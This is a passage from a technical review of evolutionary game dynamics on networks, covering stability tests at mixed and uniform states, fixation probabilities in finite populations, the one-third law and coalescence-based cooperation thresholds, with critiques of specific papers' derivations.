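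A third strategy can also bring back complicated behaviour. The same paper finds that rock-paper-scissors is chaotic on a triangle of three players if they start far enough from an equal mixture of the three strategies, but not between two players.

### Spectral tests in two other models

In the node-level equation without self-loops, the test at a mixed state fails on every network. Other models have mixed states that are stable on some networks and unstable on others.

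In Sorrentino and Mecholsky (2011), in *Stability of strategies in payoff-driven evolutionary games on networks*, players of the donation game see their neighbours' payoffs but not their strategies. Each player has an internal target μ_i, and its cooperation follows

dx_i/dt = αx_i(1 - x_i)(μ_i - x_i).

A player's target rises if the player earns more than its neighbours and falls if the player earns less. A target above 1 moves the player to full cooperation, and a target below 0 moves it to full defection. If every player mixes cooperation and defection at a steady state on a connected network, all payoffs must be equal, because otherwise someone's target would still be changing.

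Adding up a player's payoff differences with all its neighbours gives a linear function of the cooperation levels, with the matrix

B = (D - A)(bA - cD),

where D has the players' degrees on its diagonal. One eigenvalue of B is always zero. The mixed state is stable if all the others are negative, apart from shifts along the line of steady states that belongs to the zero eigenvalue. The derivation treats each eigenvector of B separately, which is exact if x_i(1 - x_i) is the same for everyone, and a good approximation if targets change much more slowly than cooperation levels.

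In an eight-player example with c = 1 and b = 1.1, the largest nonzero eigenvalue is -0.084, and every player mixes cooperation with defection and earns 0.165. At b = 1.5, one eigenvalue is +0.148, so this mixed state is unstable. Two players end up defecting, two cooperate fully and four mix, with payoffs from 0.41 to 1.29 and average cooperation of about 63%. The higher benefit makes payoffs unequal without eliminating cooperation, which a test at full defection or full cooperation would not reveal.

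Sorrentino and Mecholsky also measured how far b could rise before the mixed state lost stability. In simulated networks, mostly of 200 players, the mixed state stayed stable over a wider range of b when the network was dense, when players had similar numbers of neighbours, or when well-connected players tended to have poorly connected neighbours.

*Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) models a network whose nodes are habitat patches. Cooperators and defectors play a snowdrift game within each patch, reproduce according to their payoffs, and sometimes move to a linked patch. Defectors leave at a constant rate, while cooperators leave after defectors have cheated them a given number of times in a row.

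If all patches have the same composition, immigration and emigration cancel, so each patch has the same steady state as it would in isolation. With R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0.2, about 47% of individuals in every patch cooperate, the same share as in the well-mixed replicator equation. This mixture is stable within a patch because individuals play against others in the same patch.

Whether a state in which all patches are alike remains stable on a network depends on the Laplacian matrix, which has the total strength of each patch's links on the diagonal and minus the strength of each link elsewhere. For each eigenvalue κ of this matrix, the test subtracts κ times a two-by-two migration matrix from the two-by-two matrix for the dynamics within a patch. If all the eigenvalues of the resulting matrices have negative real parts, the patches remain alike. Once the values of κ are known, the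 test needs only two-by-two matrices, even for a large network.

With these payoffs and cooperators who leave after three consecutive defections, the critical κ is 15.13. Two patches joined by a link of strength δ have κ = 2δ, so they become different once δ exceeds 7.56. A patch with 15 links of strength 1 also makes the patches differ, wherever it lies in the network, because the largest eigenvalue of a network is never smaller than that of any part of it. The patches must stay alike if no patch has links with a total strength above 7.56.

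Past the threshold, cooperators form a majority in some patches and defectors in others. In simulations of 1,000 networks, the patches with cooperator majorities were well connected but not the most central. In the most central patches, the two types were about equally common. This separation never occurred when cooperators left after the first defection, and it occurred at lower link strengths when they were more tolerant. Fahimipour and colleagues show that the prisoner's dilemma has no such instability, because cooperators and defectors have no stable mixture within a single patch.

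### How large are the basins?

In the node-level equation, simple guarantees about the basins apply to only a small share of starting points. In a stag hunt, everyone's cooperation rises if all players start above x* and falls if they all start below it. With x* = 1/2 and ten players, each of these regions contains only about 0.1% of all starting points. If sigma_C = sigma_D, exchanging the two strategies leaves the equation unchanged, so the two uniform states have basins of equal size, but this symmetry doesn't determine how large the basins of other stable states are.

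A game on a network can have several stable states besides full cooperation and full defection. Moraes examined a stag-hunt-type game between 18 players on a branching chain. Of the 262,144 pure states, eight are stable, including these two. In the other six, some groups of players cooperate and others defect.

Conformity can remove these divided states. In the public goods model of Aurachman and Punzo (2025), in *Strategy diffusion and conformity in evolutionary dynamics on general networks*, players drift towards the local average x̄_i, which includes their own level, and also respond to payoffs:

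dx_i/dt = x̄_i - x_i + [sigma_C x̄_i - sigma_D(1 - x̄_i)](1 - x_i)x̄_i.

In the snowdrift game, Aurachman and Punzo report that all players converge to x* from any starting state, the opposite of what happens without conformity. Their proof wrongly assumes that a matrix with no negative entries always gives a non-negative quadratic form. The result itself also fails when payoffs are large. For example, on a ring of four players with sigma_C = sigma_D = -10, the alternating pattern has the eigenvalue +1/3 at x*, so x* is unstable there.

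The result does hold on every connected network if neither sigma exceeds 1 in absolute value. The highest level of cooperation in the population then falls while it is above x*, and the lowest level rises while it is below x*, provided someone cooperates at the start. Conformity must be strong enough relative to payoffs to keep neighbours from specialising.

For the stag hunt, Aurachman and Punzo give a minimum value of sigma_C that depends on sigma_D, the network and the starting levels. Above it, the squared distance to full cooperation shrinks. They prove this only at the starting levels, not along the path that follows, so the result doesn't fully establish where the population ends up. If everyone starts above x*, full cooperation is guaranteed with or without conformity.

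In simulations on a biological network with 475 nodes and sigma_D = 2, raising sigma_C from 1 to 2 changed the outcome from full defection to full cooperation from the same random starting levels. Both states are locally stable at either value of sigma_C, but x* falls from 2/3 to 1/2. On networks of ten players, the outcome of the stag hunt also depended on the network's shape, and denser connections reduced cooperation.

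## Finite populations: stability, invasion and takeover

The differential equations in the earlier sections describe average changes, so a population that starts close enough to a stable state always returns to it, but a finite population that updates at random may not. Whatever the payoffs, a lone cooperator may by chance disappear at the next step, or its strategy may spread to everyone.

### Takeover as a probability

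If players only copy one another, with no mutation, then under the random update rules described earlier, any mixed population on a connected graph can reach either uniform state. It eventually reaches one of them and stays there, although *Public goods games on any population structure* notes that cooperation can fluctuate for a very long time first.

The payoffs affect how likely cooperation is to die out or take over. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρ_C, is the probability that one cooperator, placed at random among N - 1 defectors, eventually takes over the population. The fixation probability of defection, ρ_D, is the corresponding probability for one defector among N - 1 cooperators.

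The usual benchmark is neutral drift, in which payoffs have no effect on who copies whom. All strategies then eventually descend from one of the N original players, so the average fixation probability is 1/N. On an irregular graph, each player's probability depends on its position. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) shows that under death-birth updating, a player's neutral fixation probability is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. For a hub connected to three outer players, this is 1/2 for the hub and 1/6 for each outer player.

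### Invasion and replacement

*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, defines evolutionary stability in a finite population by two conditions. Defection is stable if a lone cooperator has lower fitness than the defectors (selection opposes invasion) and if ρ_C is below 1/N (selection opposes replacement). The definition for cooperation is the same with the roles swapped.

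Their population is well-mixed. At each step one player reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random player. Selection opposes invasion by a cooperator if

(N - 1)S < T + (N - 2)P.

This inequality also determined whether the all-defect state attracts on a complete graph under unconditional imitation, although in that case it fixed every player's next move, rather than only affecting the odds as it does here.

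For replacement, let f_i and g_i be the fitness of a cooperator and a defector when i players cooperate. The number of cooperators is g_i/f_i times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one, which leads to

ρ_C = 1/[1 + Σ_m (g_1/f_1)(g_2/f_2)…(g_m/f_m)],

with m running from 1 to N - 1. Under weak selection, each ratio differs from 1 by a small amount proportional to the cooperators' payoff advantage at i. The ratio for i appears in N - i of the products, so ρ_C exceeds 1/N if the sum of these advantages, each weighted by N - i, is positive. The advantage is linear in i, so the sum has the same sign as the advantage at the weighted average of i, which is (N + 1)/3.

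In a large population, this becomes Nowak and colleagues' one-third law, under which selection favours a takeover by cooperators if both strategies are best replies to themselves and the unstable mixture x* lies below 1/3. The linear test compares the same payoffs, but at a cooperator share of 0. Similar calculations give the other rows of the table, which applies to large, well-mixed populations under weak selection. The last column uses R = 2.9, S = 1.8, T = 2.2 and P = 2, a stag hunt from *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004).

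| Question | Share of cooperators at which to compare payoffs | Cooperators' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Does a lone cooperator earn more than the defectors? | 0 | -0.2 |
| Is ρ_C above 1/N? | 1/3 | +0.1 |
| Is ρ_C above ρ_D? | 1/2 | +0.25 |
| Is ρ_D below 1/N? | 2/3 | +0.4 |
| Does a lone defector earn less than the cooperators? | 1 | +0.7 |

In the donation game, the advantage is the same at every share, so all five answers agree.

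### When the two tests disagree

In this stag hunt, both uniform states are linearly stable, with eigenvalues of -0.2 and -0.7. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless found that selection favours a takeover by cooperators in populations of 10 to 76 players. They used the payoffs themselves as fitness, so selection was not weak.

With 20 players, a lone cooperator earns 1.80 per game and the defectors earn 2.01, so selection opposes invasion by cooperators. Once six players cooperate, however, cooperators earn more than defectors. The formula gives a single cooperator a fixation probability of ρ_C = 5.6%, above the 5% under neutral drift, so selection favors the replacement of defection by cooperation. The fixation probability of a single defector, ρ_D, is only 1.0%.

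With 77 or more players, selection also opposes takeover. Selection works against cooperators until they make up 2/9 of the population, and with payoffs fixed, their probability of getting that far falls exponentially with N, which is faster than 1/N. The order of the limits therefore matters. The one-third law applies if selection becomes weak before the population becomes large, but the linear test gives the right answer for this game if the population becomes large while selection stays at a fixed strength.

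The linear test and the fixation probability can disagree even in large populations. Taylor and colleagues also examine a snowdrift game with R = 1.9, S = 1.1, T = 2 and P = 1. Each strategy can invade the other, so both uniform states fail the linear test. Yet with 650 players or more, ρ_D is below 1/N. A lone defector's strategy spreads easily at first, but the population then stays near an even mixture until chance eliminates one strategy, which is more likely to be defection.

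Such disagreements can occur only when each strategy can invade the other or neither can. Taylor and colleagues prove that if selection favours invasion by cooperators and opposes invasion by defectors, it also favours takeover only by cooperators.

Very small changes in behaviour do not remove the problem either. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, study a snowdrift game in which groups of n players contribute any amount they like. They show that for every population size, some games let a mutant with a slightly different contribution earn less while rare and still take over with a probability above 1/N. For a class of random update processes, this happens if the benefit has positive curvature and

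(N - 1)/(N - n) × (curvature of the cost)/(curvature of the benefit)

lies between 1 and 1 + 2(n - 1)/N. In a population of 100, the upper limit is 1.02 for pairs but 1.98 for groups of 50, so the linear test is much safer for games in small groups.

### A threshold for any graph

Allen and colleagues calculate when weak selection favours cooperation in the donation game under death-birth updating, on any connected graph with two-way links. Players average their payoffs over their neighbours.

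The method traces strategies backwards in time. Under neutral drift, each player got its strategy from a random neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. A player's ancestry is therefore a random walk on the graph. Two players whose ancestral walks have met must have the same strategy. The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of steps until walks from i and j meet, when one randomly chosen walker moves at each step. It also equals the expected total time that i and j have different strategies after a single mutant appears.

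These times follow from one linear equation per pair of players:

τ_ij = 1 + ½(average of τ over i's neighbours paired with j + average of τ over j's neighbours paired with i),

with τ_ii = 0. A graph of 100 players has 4,950 such equations, which a computer solves easily. For selection of arbitrary strength, no efficient method exists for all graphs unless P = NP, a famous conjecture in computer science that most experts believe to be false.

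Let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step random walk. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with players two steps away. Such a rival differs from it for a time t_2, and during that time the cooperator bears an extra cost. In return, the cooperator is more likely to have cooperating neighbours. Its neighbours are one step from it but three steps from the rival's position along the walk, so this advantage is worth b(t_3 - t_1). Selection favours cooperation if

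b(t_3 - t_1) > c t_2,

which gives the threshold b/c = t_2/(t_3 - t_1) when t_3 is larger than t_1. Above it, ρ_C is greater than 1/N and ρ_D is smaller.

On a regular graph, two walks that start at the same node take N steps on average to meet again. Allen and colleagues' formulas then give t_1 = N - 1, t_2 = N - 2 and t_3 = N + N/k - 3, so the threshold is

b/c = (N - 2)/(N/k - 2).

| Number of players, k = 4 | Threshold for b/c |
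|---|---|
| 8 | none |
| 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 100 | 4.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.02 |
| Large-population limit | 4 |

The last value gives the rule b/c = k from the replicator equation on graphs. With eight players, t_1 and t_3 are both 7, so a cooperator gets no more help from its neighbours than its rivals get from theirs. With fewer players, t_3 is smaller than t_1, and selection can favour spite, or reducing one's own payoff to harm others.

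#### More than degrees

On a star, a random walk alternates between the hub and the leaves, so walks of one and three steps are equivalent. Therefore t_1 = t_3, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation. Small changes to the graph can make the threshold finite. If an edge joins the hubs of two large stars, the threshold is 5/2. If the edge joins a leaf of each star instead, the threshold is 3. When the hubs of many large stars are connected in a complete graph, the threshold falls to 3/2, which is below the average degree of 2.

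Under the node-level replicator equation, the tests at the uniform states depended on the network only through the players' degrees. In finite populations, the degrees alone do not determine the threshold. Allen and colleagues found six-player graphs with the same degrees but different thresholds. Among 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 players, 71% had a positive threshold, which was always above the graph's average degree.

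Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. If each player in a large population has one link of weight s and three links of weight 1, the threshold is (s + 3)²/(s² + 3), which falls from 4 at s = 1 to about 2.3 at s = 5 and 1.6 at s = 10. A player who helps a close partner is more likely to get that partner's help in return.

### Two different expansions

A linear stability test keeps the payoffs fixed, considers a small disturbance, and gives an eigenvalue. The weak-selection calculation starts from one mutant, follows the population until it is uniform, and assumes that the payoffs have only a small effect. It works out which mixed states a neutral population passes through, then adds up the small effect that selection would have in each. The result is a first-order correction to the neutral fixation probability, 1/N.

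For a regular graph, with w as the strength of selection, the correction gives

ρ_C ≈ (1/N){1 + (w/2)[b(N/k - 2) - c(N - 2)]}.

With N = 100, k = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the probability ρ_C that a single cooperator's lineage takes over the population is 0.97% at b = 4 and 1.085% at b = 5. Selection favours cooperation in the second case, because ρ_C exceeds the neutral value 1/N = 1%, yet almost 99% of lone cooperators' lineages still die out. If rare mutations introduce both strategies equally often, the population spends a share ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) of its time in full cooperation, where ρ_D is the corresponding probability for a single defector. This share is about 54% at b = 5. In a differential equation, by contrast, a positive eigenvalue would imply that cooperation grows from any small initial level.

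Allen and colleagues' formula for the expected change in the share of cooperators shows that selection at first works against a lone cooperator at every b/c, because the cooperator bears the cost of helping and only defectors receive the benefit. The eigenvalue that Ohtsuki and Nowak find at full defection can be positive only because it applies after clusters have formed. Cooperation would therefore fail, at every b/c, a test that switched one player and measured only the next step, but it passes the fixation test for 100 players with four neighbours each when b/c is above 4.26.

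Allen and colleagues tested the threshold outside the weak-selection limit on four kinds of graph with 100 players and found that it was still highly accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%.

### Network degree and several kinds of mutant

*Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) extends the finite-population definition to three-strategy games, in which two kinds of mutant may be present at once, on random regular networks under birth-death updating and weak selection. The resident strategy must have higher average fitness than each mutant type, and each mutant type's fixation probability must be below its initial share of the population.

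For two strategies on a large network, their formula says that selection opposes a takeover by cooperators if

(k + 1)sigma_C < (2k - 1)sigma_D.

This is the one-third law applied to the replicator equation on graphs. The condition holds exactly when the corrected advantage of cooperating is negative at x = 1/3. In Taylor and colleagues' stag hunt with k = 10, the eigenvalue at full defection is -0.14, so full defection is locally stable. But the advantage at x = 1/3 is +0.16, so weak selection still favours cooperation replacing defection.

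The invasion condition is more questionable. Under this condition, defectors in the donation game resist invasion only if b/c is below k - 1, although by the same paper's takeover condition they resist replacement at any b/c. With k = 4 and b = 5c, rare cooperators decline, as the eigenvalue of -2c correctly predicts, even though those in clusters have an average payoff of about 2.7c and most defectors get almost nothing. The cooperators with the highest payoffs are inside the clusters, where their offspring mostly replace other cooperators. Higher average fitness therefore does not guarantee growth on a network. The formula also includes payoffs to a lone mutant from neighbours of its own type, which it cannot have.

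With three strategies, each resident faces two types of mutant and so has four critical degrees, one for invasion and one for replacement by each type. Dubey and Chakraborty map these degrees for populations of 11 to 200 players with ten mutants. The third game below includes a "bourgeois" strategy, in which a player fights for a resource if they own it and gives way otherwise.

| Game | Infinite well-mixed population | Low-degree network |
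|---|---|---|
| Coordination | every pure strategy is stable | only the strategy with the highest payoff against itself is stable |
| Rock-paper-scissors, with paper earning most against itself | no pure strategy is stable | paper is stable |
| Hawk-dove-bourgeois | bourgeois is stable | bourgeois is not stable |

The invasion condition sets the boundary in rock-paper-scissors, so the problem above also affects that result. The paper's equation for average growth contains an extra term for the payoffs that residents and mutants earn against each other. Including this term would lower the degree below which paper resists scissors, and could eliminate the stable region. In the coordination and hawk-dove-bourgeois games, the fixation probabilities set the boundary instead.

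The mix of mutants matters because each type also plays against the other. Dubey and Chakraborty split the ten mutants one to nine and nine to one. In their conditions, the split appears only in terms multiplied by the mutants' share of the population or by its square. The split can therefore change the result for ten mutants among 50 players, but has little effect for ten among 10,000. A linear test at a uniform state omits the split because interactions between two rare types are a second-order effect.

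### Games that change with the players' behaviour

In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) extend the coalescence method to games that change from round to round. In one version, two players who both cooperate next play a donation game with benefit b_1, while any other pair next plays one with a smaller benefit b_2. Under weak selection, this is approximately a fixed game with

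R = b_1 - c, S = -c, T = b_2 and P = 0.

Hence sigma_C = b_1 - b_2 - c and sigma_D = c. In a well-mixed population, full defection always passes the linear test, and full cooperation passes it if b_1 - b_2 exceeds c. Under the stricter one-third law, selection favours a takeover by cooperators in a large population only if b_1 - b_2 exceeds 3c.

Zhang and colleagues find the same value of 3 for complete graphs. For N players under death-birth updating, their threshold is

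b_1/c = -(N - 1) + (N + 1)(b_1 - b_2)/(3c).

They interpret a positive threshold for b_1/c as a minimum, but on a complete graph it is a maximum. With ten players and b_1 - b_2 = 4c, the threshold is about 5.7. Under Nowak and colleagues' replacement condition, selection with these payoffs favours cooperation at b_1 = 5c but not at b_1 = 7c. Because the difference is fixed, raising b_1 also raises b_2, and in a small well-mixed group this extra help mainly benefits a cooperator's competitors.

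On sparse graphs, b_1 must exceed the threshold, as usual. With c = 1 and b_1 - b_2 = 1, changing games in the donation game lowered the required b_1 from 9.92 to 6.84 on a Barabási-Albert graph, and simulations agreed closely. The same kind of change made cooperation harder in the snowdrift game because of how the payoffs differ. When a cooperator meets a defector in the donation game, only the defector loses from the smaller benefit. In the snowdrift game, both players share the benefit, so the lone cooperator loses as well. This loss makes full defection more stable against rare cooperators. It also outweighs the gain from mutual cooperation at x = 1/3, where the fixation test compares payoffs.
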